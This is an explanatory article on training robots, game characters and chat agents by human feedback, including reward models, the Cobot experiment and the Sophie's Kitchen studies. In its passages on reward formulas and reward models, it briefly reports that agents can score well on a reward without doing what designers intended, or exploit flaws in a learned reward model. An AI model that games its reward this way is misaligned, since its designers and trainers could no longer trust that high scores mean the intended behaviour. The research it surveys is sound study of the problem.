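# Teaching robots, game characters and assistive devices by human feedback: case studies and what they showed about human trainers

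## How people train an agent: rewards, comparisons, guidance and corrections

Methods for learning from human feedback let a person teach a machine by responding to what it does, instead of programming each movement. Since about 2000, researchers have used these methods on characters in online worlds and games, robots, prosthetic arms and exoskeletons, and later on language models. Researchers call the machine an agent, whether it has a body or exists only in software. The person is its trainer, who may be the engineer who built the agent or someone who has never written code. A trainer might press a button to show approval, pick the better of two video clips, or move a robot's arm by hand. A learning algorithm then uses this feedback to change the agent's behaviour.

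### A goal that is easier to judge than to write

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, a wheeled robot called Nexi had to approach a marker and stop about two feet (60 cm) short of it, roughly the distance two people keep in conversation.

Engineers normally start with a formula that scores every moment of the robot's behaviour. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a typical one for steering a robot through crowds. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. If it is less than 0.25 metres from the nearest person's body, it scores 10 × (distance − 0.25), so it loses one point at 0.15 metres. Otherwise, it has no penalty for closeness and earns 4 points per metre of progress. It also loses 0.025 points at every time step.

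Other designers choose different discomfort distances. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), on a two-legged robot, uses 0.2 metres for people in a happy mood, 0.35 metres for a neutral mood and 0.5 metres for a negative one. The researchers found the best mix of reward terms hard to identify because the terms interact, and they settled by trial and error on a mix they call suboptimal.

Two studies suggest that a polite distance depends on the robot's posture, the setting and the person. A designer would have to put all of that into the formula, which is part of the difficulty. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot walk towards 41 seated people, who pressed a mouse button when it was as close as they found comfortable. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when it held its arms straight out than when its arms hung down. The distance that would suit four people in five ranged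 from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on posture. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, asked 19 people to chat with a tall humanoid at four distances. Average comfort fell only slightly, from 8.3 out of 10 at two metres to 7.6 at half a metre, but individual ratings at half a metre ranged from 2.8 to 9.8. Walking through a crowd and approaching a seated person are different tasks, so these figures don't prove the crowd formula wrong.

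After one practice trial, the 41 people in the approach experiment could press the button when the robot had come close enough, without needing a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for this kind of goal, where people can recognise the behaviour they want but may be unable to specify or demonstrate it. They also warned that an agent may score well on a simple formula without doing what its designers wanted.

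*SPLC* (2026), also on robots in crowds, agrees that handcrafted rewards struggle to capture social norms, but it avoids human annotators too, because their subjectivity can bias the result. It generates the judgements automatically, from criteria that its designers rank by priority. This removes the annotators' inconsistency, but it also means that the designers again decide what counts as good manners.

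### State, action, policy and reward

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state describes the situation the agent uses to choose what to do. Nexi's state was two numbers, the distance and the angle to the marker. An action is a move the agent can make, and Nexi had four: turn left, turn right, go forward and stay still. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "if the marker is ahead, go forward when it is more than 60 cm away and stay still when it is nearer".

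A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning algorithms use trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the standard setup, which Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, the agent senses the state at each time step, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. It aims to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. Many algorithms do this by estimating a value for each pair of state and action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and behaves well afterwards.

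Most algorithms also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 points five steps ahead counts as 5.9 points now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### Five signals a trainer can send

Evaluative feedback is a signal of approval or disapproval of what the agent did. The robot Nexi's trainer used a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Researchers call these numbers human reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, stress that the trainer only has to watch, judge and press a button. But this feedback gives the agent little information. A −1 after a bad stop shows that the stop was bad, but not whether the robot should have stopped sooner or later.

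A preference is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, without a score for either. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and found that in some domains people compared clips more easily than they scored them. The learner gets only an ordering. If the robot halts 10 cm from someone's face in one clip and hits the person in the other, any trainer will pick the near miss, but the robot can't learn from that choice that stopping so close is rude.

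A trainer gives guidance by telling or showing the agent what to do next, for example by saying "back up a little" or pointing at a spot on the floor. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, separate guidance from feedback because it refers to the future, and standard reinforcement learning has no input for it. The trainer has to know the right move and convey it in time. Knox and Stone discuss a similar input, advice of the form "in this situation, do that", and observe that a trainer can often see that an agent did badly without being able to say why. The trainer can still easily give a −1 in such cases, even though advice is hard to give.

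In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task and the agent imitates it. For example, the trainer might steer a robot to the right spot by remote control (teleoperation) while the robot records the action taken in each state. Demonstrations carry more detail than any other signal, but the trainer must be able to do the task. This is hard with some agents, and Knox and Stone mention robots with more moving parts than a simple controller can handle and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. A skilled trainer's demonstrations also cover only the states that skilled control leads to, so a robot that later strays from the path may have no example to copy. According to Knox and colleagues, one advantage of feedback is that trainers give it in the situations the agent actually reaches.

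In a correction, the trainer takes over or overrides the agent while it acts, and the system records this as an example of what the agent should have done. For example, the trainer might grab a robot and pull it back 20 cm, which shows the learner that its own movement was wrong and that a particular alternative was better. The trainer has to keep watching and be quick enough to step in. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a line of earlier work treats such pushes as evidence of the reward the person has in mind. The same paper adds a method in which the person corrects the robot by moving things in the scene instead of touching it.

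Researchers classify these kinds of feedback in different ways. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) treats preferences as evaluative feedback and demonstrations as guidance, and adds a category for implicit feedback. The eye-tracking in the comfort study is one attempt at an implicit signal. A simple classifier predicted from people's gaze and pupils whether they felt comfortable, with moderate success.

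The same learning method can also use different signals. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, turned a correction into a preference for the improved movement over the original, and a demonstration into a preference for the expert's movement over random behaviour. Agents trained on the various signals performed about equally well in several simulated environments but fell well short of the true reward in others. The feedback came from software that imitated a trainer, so the experiment provides much more evidence about the algorithms than about people.

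### Which action did the trainer mean?

Credit assignment means deciding which earlier action or situation a piece of feedback refers to. Suppose the robot creeps one step too close, but has begun to back away by the time the trainer presses −1. A learner that ties the −1 to the current action will penalise the retreat. Knox and Stone's TAMER framework handles this delay by spreading the feedback from each press over the last few moments.

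Ordinary reinforcement learning has a harder version of this problem, because a reward at the end of a task may be due to any action along the way. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes this difficulty, since a person can foresee where an action will lead and judge it at once. Their argument holds only when the trainer can foresee the outcome. Preferences bring back some of the difficulty, because a choice between two clips covers everything in them, and the learner needs many comparisons to work out which moments mattered.

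### The reward model

Christiano and colleagues estimate that their kind of agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge every step. The usual remedy is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a trainer would judge a behaviour. The agent acts, the trainer judges a sample of what it did, and an algorithm fits the model to those judgements. The agent then practises with the model's predictions as its reward while the trainer judges new samples. The model also generalises, so a −1 at 30 cm lowers the predicted reward at 32 cm, where nobody has given feedback.

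For preferences, nearly everyone fits the model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the model's predicted rewards for the two behaviours, added up over each clip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by assigning each item a positive strength and assuming that the chance a judge picks A is A's share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r gives the expression above.

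If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from the trainer's choices. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the trainer's choice. If the model predicts a reward for A that is 1 higher than for B, the penalty is 0.31 when the trainer picks A and 1.31 when the trainer picks B. The algorithm adjusts the two rewards much more in the second case. Over hundreds of comparisons, the predicted rewards settle at the values that best explain the choices.

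The formula makes two strong assumptions about the trainer, that a single hidden scale underlies all of their choices and that they make fewer mistakes the further apart two behaviours are on that scale. At a difference of 10, it predicts about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons. People misread the screen or press the wrong key more often than that, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of choosing the better behaviour at 0.95 and lowers it to about 0.91 for a difference of 3. Metz and colleagues multiply the rewards in the formula by a rationality coefficient. The modelled trainer chooses at random when this coefficient is zero and makes no mistakes when it is infinite.

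A single reward scale causes trouble when several people train one agent. Suppose half of them want the robot to stop at 50 cm and half at a metre. The best-fitting model gives both stops the same reward, as if no trainer had a preference between them. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids this by fitting a separate model for each user.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the more practical worry that the algorithm fits the model to predict comparisons, but the agent learns to maximise the model's scores. The agent may therefore drift into behaviour that no trainer compared, where the model's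 predictions are guesses. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept their agents from exploiting these weaknesses in the model.

### What standard reinforcement learning assumes about its reward

Reinforcement learning was developed with rewards computed from formulas, and its algorithms rely on properties of those formulas. Thomaz and colleagues list several: the reward follows a fixed rule, positive and negative rewards are usually symmetrical, and each reward refers to the current state or the action just taken.

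A reward formula gives a stop at 60 cm the same reward on the first attempt as on the hundredth. Knox and Stone suspected that human trainers, by contrast, expect more for the same +1 as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. Isbell and colleagues warned that people may also grow bored or irritated with an action they used to like.

A reward formula scores every step, and a zero is a score like any other. A human trainer who sends nothing may be indifferent, distracted, or satisfied and no longer giving feedback. Knox and Stone's basic algorithm therefore does not learn from silence.

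A reward formula scores what the robot has already done, but a human trainer may also use rewards to guide what it does next. A trainer who presses +1 as the robot starts to slow down may be praising the approach so far or urging the robot to stop, and the robot receives the same number in both cases.

A reward formula uses the same state as the agent, which standard theory assumes is the true state. A human trainer judges what they can see from where they stand. If the robot's sensors lose track of a person, it can still record a distance of two metres while the trainer watches it roll up to that person's knees. The trainer's −1 is fair, but the learner associates it with being two metres away. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a trainer can see of what the agent perceives, intends and has learned.

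How much these assumptions matter in practice varies by project. It depends partly on who the trainers were, since someone who wrote the algorithm will avoid mistakes that a patient or a paid contractor makes. It also helps to know which signal the trainers sent, how much of it the agent needed, what went wrong between trainer and learner, and what the designers changed as a result.

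## Players as trainers: Cobot in an online community

In 2000, a group at AT&T Labs let users of LambdaMOO, an online chat community, train a software character called Cobot. LambdaMOO is a text-only world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. It is laid out as a mansion, and the people in each room share one conversation. Besides typing what they want to say, they can type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort", which everyone in the room sees as a line of narration. LambdaMOO had 4,836 active accounts at the time, and many users had known each other for years.

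Cobot arrived in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It kept count of who did what to whom, and users could ask it who their closest companions were or who behaved most like them. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that users directed about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot before it offered these statistics, and more than 50 afterwards. Users hugged it, argued with it and spanked it, so Cobot had plenty of potential trainers before it could learn from them.

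On 10 May 2000, the designers added a learning system that let Cobot act without being prompted, and they logged the results until 10 October. They chose learning over hand-written rules for when each action was appropriate because they expected such rules to be inaccurate and to become outdated as tastes changed.

### Nine actions and two strengths of feedback

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four started a conversation topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political section of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a roll call, a local word game in which one person announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot built one kind of roll call from a noun in the recent conversation and the other from a verb phrase. It could also comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"),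 introduce two people it had never seen interact, or stay silent.

The designers made silence one of Cobot's options so that it could learn to be quiet. LambdaMOO users had little patience for automated chatter. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes testing the system in a private room with a few friendly users, partly to work out how often it should speak.

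Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot at any time, which sent the learner a positive or negative number respectively. Users already hugged and spanked each other, often in play, to show approval or disapproval, so the designers counted several of these verbs as feedback too but gave them less weight. This let people train Cobot during ordinary conversation, but someone who hugged Cobot just to say hello could also be rewarding its last action.

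To assign credit, Cobot counted any feedback that arrived before its next chosen action towards the current one, and its algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions. Minutes passed between actions, so people had plenty of time to respond, and slow feedback did less harm than it would with a moving robot.

The rule caused a different problem, because Cobot still had all its older behaviour. Suppose it announces that it wants to discuss sports, and two minutes later gives a witty answer to somebody's question. If a user rewards the answer, the learner credits the sports announcement. Cobot gave no sign of which actions came from the learning system. Some users could easily tell, but others occasionally rewarded or punished the older behaviour. Isbell and colleagues treat this feedback as noise in the training.

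Users must have found silence especially hard to reward on purpose, since Cobot looked the same when it had chosen to stay quiet as when it was between actions. A user who wanted a quieter Cobot could still punish the other eight actions.

### Separate preferences for each user

The designers gave each user a separate value function (a value for each pair of state and action), learned from that user's feedback alone. They had three reasons for not learning a single function from everybody's feedback.

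People like different things, so Cobot had to consider who was in the room. A single learner would have had to discover from its data how much the people present mattered. The data were also scarce, at fewer than 700 examples a month, and users would lose interest in training if they saw no effect. Recording whether each of roughly 250 people was present in one shared state would have created 2^250 possible combinations, which would have slowed learning. The designers also expected a few people to do far more training than everyone else, and they didn't want those few to control how Cobot behaved towards the whole community.

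With separate functions, Cobot could not apply what it learned from one person to another. It had to start from scratch with each newcomer, even if everyone else in the room agreed.

Each user also had their own state, with features for how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had recently used, how fast the conversation was moving, which room Cobot was in and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Every feature had a weight for each action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One extra feature was always on while the user was present, so its weights represented which actions the user liked regardless of the situation.

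### Combining people who disagree

Cobot drew its actions from a mixture of the policies of the people present. For the method, Isbell and colleagues cite *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) by Shelton, a member of their group. Shelton starts from the problem that rewards from different people aren't comparable. Someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large as another person's shouldn't have twice the control.

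His solution is to give each person the same amount of voting weight, which they spread over the possible situations. The probability of action a in situation x is then

π(x, a) = Σ αs(x) vs(x, a) / Σ αs(x)

The sums run over the people present. vs(x, a) is the share of person s's vote that goes to action a in situation x, and αs(x) is how much of their total weight they assign to that situation. Somebody who cares about only one situation can put all their weight there and leave the other situations to other people.

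Equal votes can still produce a poor compromise if everyone votes for exactly what they want. Suppose one user wants only roll calls, and another wants half roll calls and half silence. Averaging the two gives 75% roll calls. The second user would do better to vote entirely for silence, because the average would then be the half-and-half mix they wanted. Shelton's algorithm works out such tactical votes for every user and stops at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own vote.

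The algorithm stores what people want separately from how they vote, and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves. In the example, the second user's vote for total silence makes sense only while the roll-call enthusiast is in the room. If the algorithm stored only the votes, the second user would be left alone with a silent Cobot when the enthusiast went home.

Shelton tested this in small simulations, without human trainers. In one, an agent could travel around two loops that met in the middle. One source gave a reward when the agent went around the left loop, and the other when it went around the right. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards can stay on its first loop forever and never do what the other source rewards. An agent that averages the two ideal policies wavers near the middle. With Shelton's algorithm, the agent picked a direction at random in the middle,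 quickly completed that loop and then chose again.

In a busy room, any such scheme reduces one person's influence. For example, suppose one user's policy chooses roll calls 99% of the time, and nine other users' policies choose all nine actions equally often. Two of the nine actions are roll calls, so those nine policies each choose a roll call about 22% of the time, and a plain average of all ten gives roll calls about a 30% chance. But the nine users may not want variety. Cobot began with every action equally likely, so a user who had never given feedback had the same policy as one who liked an even mix.

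### A few people did most of the training

Isbell and colleagues logged 63,123 actions from the learning system, about one every three and a half minutes. Users gave feedback on only 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more.

User M, the most active trainer the researchers describe, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total. Cobot's policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice among the nine actions.

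The researchers also measured the entropy of each policy, which is zero if Cobot always picks the same action and 2.2 if it picks all nine equally often. Entropy was 1.93 for User S, so Cobot still used a wide range of actions. For User M it was 0.03. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would have given about 0.7, so Cobot must have learned to use one of them almost exclusively.

User M gave feedback on more than eight times as many actions as User S, which may explain part of the difference between their policies. User M may also have had a stronger preference. The counts don't fully measure how much feedback each user gave, because a user who rewarded the same action three times added only one to the count. On average, User S gave about 1.5 units of feedback per action and User M about 1.0.

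For most of the other users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random. Isbell and colleagues think that these users gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that many may not have had a consistent one.

A few users wanted different things in different situations. User O seemed to dislike roll calls, especially when there had been several already or Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and appeared to want different behaviour there than in the Living Room. The researchers found these cases by looking for features whose weights differed from those of the always-on feature. Their observations of the users suggested that the patterns made sense, but these are still interpretations of a handful of people.

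Cobot's actions clearly shifted towards the preferences of User M or User S when either came in, and became more even again when that person left. Each user's learned policy favoured the actions that user had rewarded most, with close agreement across all nine actions. This is good evidence that the algorithm learned what its dedicated trainers rewarded, but it doesn't show whether people enjoyed the result. Some users complained that Cobot as a whole had added to the noise in the Living Room or changed the way people interacted there.

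### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas successful reinforcement learning usually raises it. Isbell and colleagues also added up all the feedback, counting positive and negative alike, and this total fell too. Users were therefore giving less feedback overall, since the total would have stayed level if they had merely switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it.

The first of the researchers' two explanations is that tastes drifted. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and the researchers had often seen them welcome a new feature and later find it irritating. If tastes did drift, there is no fixed reward function to learn, and a policy that suited someone in May could annoy them by September. The researchers base this explanation on their experience of the community and acknowledge that drift is hard to quantify there.

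The other explanation is that users stopped responding once they were satisfied with Cobot's behavior, because they had little reason to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The main evidence is that users M and S gave feedback less often over time even though Cobot had learned their preferences. Boredom with training could also explain this decline, however, and two users are too few to tell which explanation is right. Thomaz and colleagues found the opposite trend in their laboratory game, Sophie's Kitchen.

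Nobody can repeat the Cobot experiment to find out, because its trainers were a particular community scattered around the world, and anyone who stayed on would already know Cobot in a second run. The designers also had no matching community in which Cobot ignored feedback, which would have shown how much people's responses declined for other reasons.

### What silence does to a learner

If satisfied trainers stop giving feedback, a system that counts silence as neutral will gradually unlearn what they taught it. For example, a simple learner might score each action by its average feedback and record a zero whenever nobody responds. A user gives +1 to each of the first 20 roll calls, so roll calls score 1.0. The user is then content and doesn't respond to the next 80, so the score falls to 0.2. The user has also rewarded two of the learner's five introductions, which gives introductions a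 score of 0.4. The learner now ranks introductions above roll calls, even though the user's opinion of roll calls never changed.

Punishments fade in the same way. If a user punishes the first ten sports announcements and gives no feedback on the next ten, the announcements' score rises from −1 to −0.5. The gap between the scores of liked and disliked actions narrows until the behaviour gets bad enough for the user to start training again.

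Treating silence as approval would be no better. About 95% of Cobot's actions drew no response, so it would have counted nearly everything it did as a success. A learner can instead ignore silence, as Knox and Stone's basic algorithm does. It then keeps what a satisfied trainer taught it, but it also keeps acting on preferences the trainer no longer has, unless the trainer punishes the behaviour they used to like.

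A trainer's history could help separate these cases. If someone like User M stops responding after giving hundreds of rewards for roll calls, and Cobot is still making roll calls, contentment is at least a plausible explanation. When someone who gave three rewards in May stops responding, their silence is almost no evidence of what they want.

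## Sophie's Kitchen: what untrained people mean by a reward

Cobot's designers had to guess why users rewarded it or stopped responding. Thomaz and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied trainers in a laboratory instead. They invited 18 people to play Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The game logged every action and reward, and an experimenter talked to each player afterwards.

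The researchers wanted to test whether a person's reward is always a judgement of what the agent has just done, an assumption behind Cobot and several other systems.

### Baking a cake by trial and error

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object in its hand on another one. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists a correct sequence of 28 actions.

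The places and contents of these objects combine into about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters. After a disaster, the game gives Sophie a reward of −1, clears up the kitchen and starts a new trial. It also deducts 0.04 points in every state except the goal, to encourage short sequences.

To send a reward, the player holds down the mouse button and drags up for a green box or down for a red one. The size of the box sets the reward, between −1 and +1. Sophie keeps moving while the player does this.

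Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value, Q, for each pair of state and action. When action a in state s leads to a new state s′, the algorithm updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new state. The discount factor γ was 0.75. The learning rate α was 0.3, so each experience moved the old value 30% of the way towards the new estimate. Sophie then chose at random among the actions with the highest or nearly the highest values.

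With a discount factor of 0.75, a reward of 1 for a finished cake is worth only 0.75^27, or about 0.0004, at the first of 28 steps. Sophie would also rarely finish a cake by chance, so the player's rewards along the way were Sophie's main source of information about the early steps.

### Rewards for actions still to come

Players could click on an object while sending a reward to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, because the researchers had added the option only to find out what people would try to communicate.

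Someone giving feedback would normally click on the object Sophie had just used. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards fitted this pattern. Fifteen players also rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie, as it does at the start of the task, when she had done nothing with it that deserved praise. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these players were telling Sophie what to pick up next, and several players said so in their interviews.

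Such a reward is anticipatory, meaning that it refers to an action the agent has yet to take. Q-learning credits it to the previous action instead. Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon, puts it back on the shelf, and then receives a +1 that the player means as "pick up the bowl next". If all values start at zero, the value of putting the spoon back becomes

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The mistake can also spread to other actions. If Sophie picks up the spoon again and gets no reward, the value of picking it up rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, because this leads to a state where putting the spoon back has a high value. With everything on the shelf, picking up the spoon now has a higher value than picking up the bowl. (The penalty of 0.04 is left out here. Including it would change the first result from 0.3 to 0.288.)

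Further experience can correct the error. If Sophie puts the spoon back once more and the player sends nothing, the value of that action falls from 0.3 to about 0.23. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie the task, although their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

The count of 15 players includes anyone who rewarded an empty bowl or tray even once. The game also encouraged pointing, since its instructions described clicking on an object as a way of saying "this is what I'm talking about". Players with a plain reward button might try to guide Sophie less often. But well over half of the players gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards to empty ones on the shelf, so these rewards were more than occasional slips.

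### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly, so Sophie's improvement, which was the researchers' first explanation, does not fully account for the praise.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and felt bad about punishing it. Some also said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback.

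Players may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. Q-learning lowers the value of a punished action immediately, but the player sees a difference only when Sophie returns to the same state, which can take a long time. A player who sends a −1 and sees Sophie carry on could reasonably think Sophie is ignoring them.

Anticipatory rewards could also explain part of the positive bias. When a player sends a positive reward to mean "pick up the bowl next", it is logged as praise.

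A later version of the game gives some support to the encouragement explanation. It let players direct a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the general surroundings, and the numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal. The summary gives no figures for the change, so its size is unclear. In an earlier article, also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal explain that they added a separate motivation signal to find out whether people wanted to encourage the agent as well as judge its actions. If players can use that signal for encouragement, their ordinary rewards should be closer to a judgement of each action.

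### Players changed how they taught

Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers, after the experience with Cobot, had expected feedback to decline over a session. By the third quarter, many players were giving about one reward per action.

Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in the players' mental model of how Sophie learned. Many players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. They described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This fairly describes how Q-learning looks from outside, since the agent explores almost at random and the benefit often appears only when it starts again after a failure.

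Many players also tried object rewards early on and later stopped, explaining that the rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because clicking on an object made no difference to the algorithm.

Feedback may also have risen because most players preferred praising to punishing, and a Sophie that made fewer mistakes gave them more to praise. The contrast with Cobot may also come from the setting. Sophie's players expected to spend 20 to 40 minutes on the game and earned more if Sophie did well in a final test, while Cobot's users could train it for months and had no such incentive.

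The players were not taught how Sophie's algorithm worked, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with wide variation. Some may have recognised the algorithm's behaviour from their own work. A software error interrupted four sessions, which left only 13 complete, successful sessions for some of the analyses.

Even an accurate mental model didn't lead to ideal teaching. Players gave the least feedback early on, when rewards help Q-learning most.

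### A separate signal for guidance

The researchers next gave players a second signal. Right-clicking on an object drew a yellow square around it and directed Sophie's attention to it. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to wait for this guidance. If the player gave any, Sophie chose at random among the available actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as before. Players could still send rewards with the left button, but could no longer attach them to an object.

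In the earlier example, the player would right-click on the bowl, and Sophie, with its hands empty, would pick it up. If the player then sent a +1 reward, the value of picking up the bowl would rise to 0.3. The guidance affects only Sophie's next action, while the learned values change through rewards.

Eleven people played with guidance, and Thomaz compared them with 17 who had used feedback alone.

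| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training trials | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Time spent in useful states | 60% | 72% |

Thomaz counted a state as useful if it lay on a route to the cake that never repeated a state and was at most 25% longer than the shortest route. By this measure, guidance kept Sophie's exploration closer to the recipe.

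Players decided when to stop training, which makes the first two rows harder to interpret. Subtracting the failed trials leaves 9.6 other trials per player without guidance and 2.8 with it, so about half of the drop in trials came from players finishing after fewer successful attempts. Sophie may have needed less practice, or guided players may have become confident sooner. Failures before the first success, which fell by 41%, are a better measure because they don't depend on when a player stopped afterwards.

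The two groups were small, and Thomaz recruited the guidance group separately instead of assigning players at random, so differences between the people could have affected the results. The pause before each action may also have helped by giving players more time to watch Sophie and send a reward before it moved on.

Thomaz also did the training herself, ten times with guidance and ten times without, on a shortened version of the task. She rewarded or punished every action in both conditions, and when giving guidance she pointed to the right object at every opportunity. Sophie took an average of 93 actions with guidance and 152 without. Using a single trainer removes differences between trainers, but Thomaz knew the algorithm and expected a particular result. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that guidance helps, though they don't reliably show how much it would help other people.

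### Looking at an object before acting

A trainer can guide an agent more efficiently if they know when it needs help. Thomaz therefore added a gaze signal. Before acting, Sophie spent one second looking at the object involved in each of its top-rated actions. If several actions had similar values, Sophie looked around for longer. As it became more certain, it looked at fewer objects and moved faster.

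She tested this on the web with a shorter task. The online kitchen had no bowl or spoon, so Sophie only had to put the flour and eggs in the tray and put the tray in the oven. The website randomly assigned players to versions of the game, some with guidance and gaze and others with guidance and a pause of constant length.

With gaze, the share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had three or more top-rated actions rose from 36% to 48%, while the share they gave when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. Both categories include cases with exactly three options. Without those cases, guidance with four or five options rose from 15% to 21% of the total, and guidance with one or two options fell from 64% to 52%, which was still about half.

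The gaze version also gave players more time when Sophie had more options, because each option added a second. Some of the extra guidance may have come from this longer wait. A fairer comparison would make Sophie wait just as long without looking at anything. The statistical evidence is also modest, because Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, the rise from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

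Thomaz reports that gaze improved the timing of guidance, but does not show that Sophie learned faster as a result. Better-timed guidance would plausibly help, but a player can still point to the wrong object.

### Undoing a punished action

Another change addressed the complaint that Sophie ignored punishment. If the player sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie still lowered the value of its last action but also reversed that action when it could. It turned back after a turn, put down what it had picked up, or picked up what it had put down. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding flour to the tray.

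For example, suppose Sophie turns towards the oven with the eggs in its hand. The original Sophie might get a −1 for turning and still drop the eggs in the oven, because the punishment would affect only a later visit to the same state. With undo, Sophie responds to the −1 by turning away from the oven before it can drop them.

Thomaz tested the change with 97 web players, again assigned at random. Failed trials fell from an average of 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie reached its first success after 165 actions instead of 209. The total number of training actions fell less, from 256 to 224, and that difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison is better evidence than the guidance one, because the group was larger and the assignment was random.

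MacQuarrie's summary reports that undo also helped players feel that Sophie no longer ignored their punishments. That fits the second explanation for the positive bias. But neither the summary nor Thomaz's thesis reports whether players then punished Sophie more, which would test that explanation directly.

Undo is based on the assumption that a punishment means "go back". Thomaz used a different interpretation for Leonardo, a physical humanoid robot that learned tasks through spoken instructions. If the person said "not quite" after Leonardo demonstrated a task, the robot expected the person to lead it through the remaining steps, and it then stored the completed sequence as a new example. Here the criticism meant "keep going", and reversing the last step could have destroyed correct work. Thomaz argues that a learning agent will probably need both responses.

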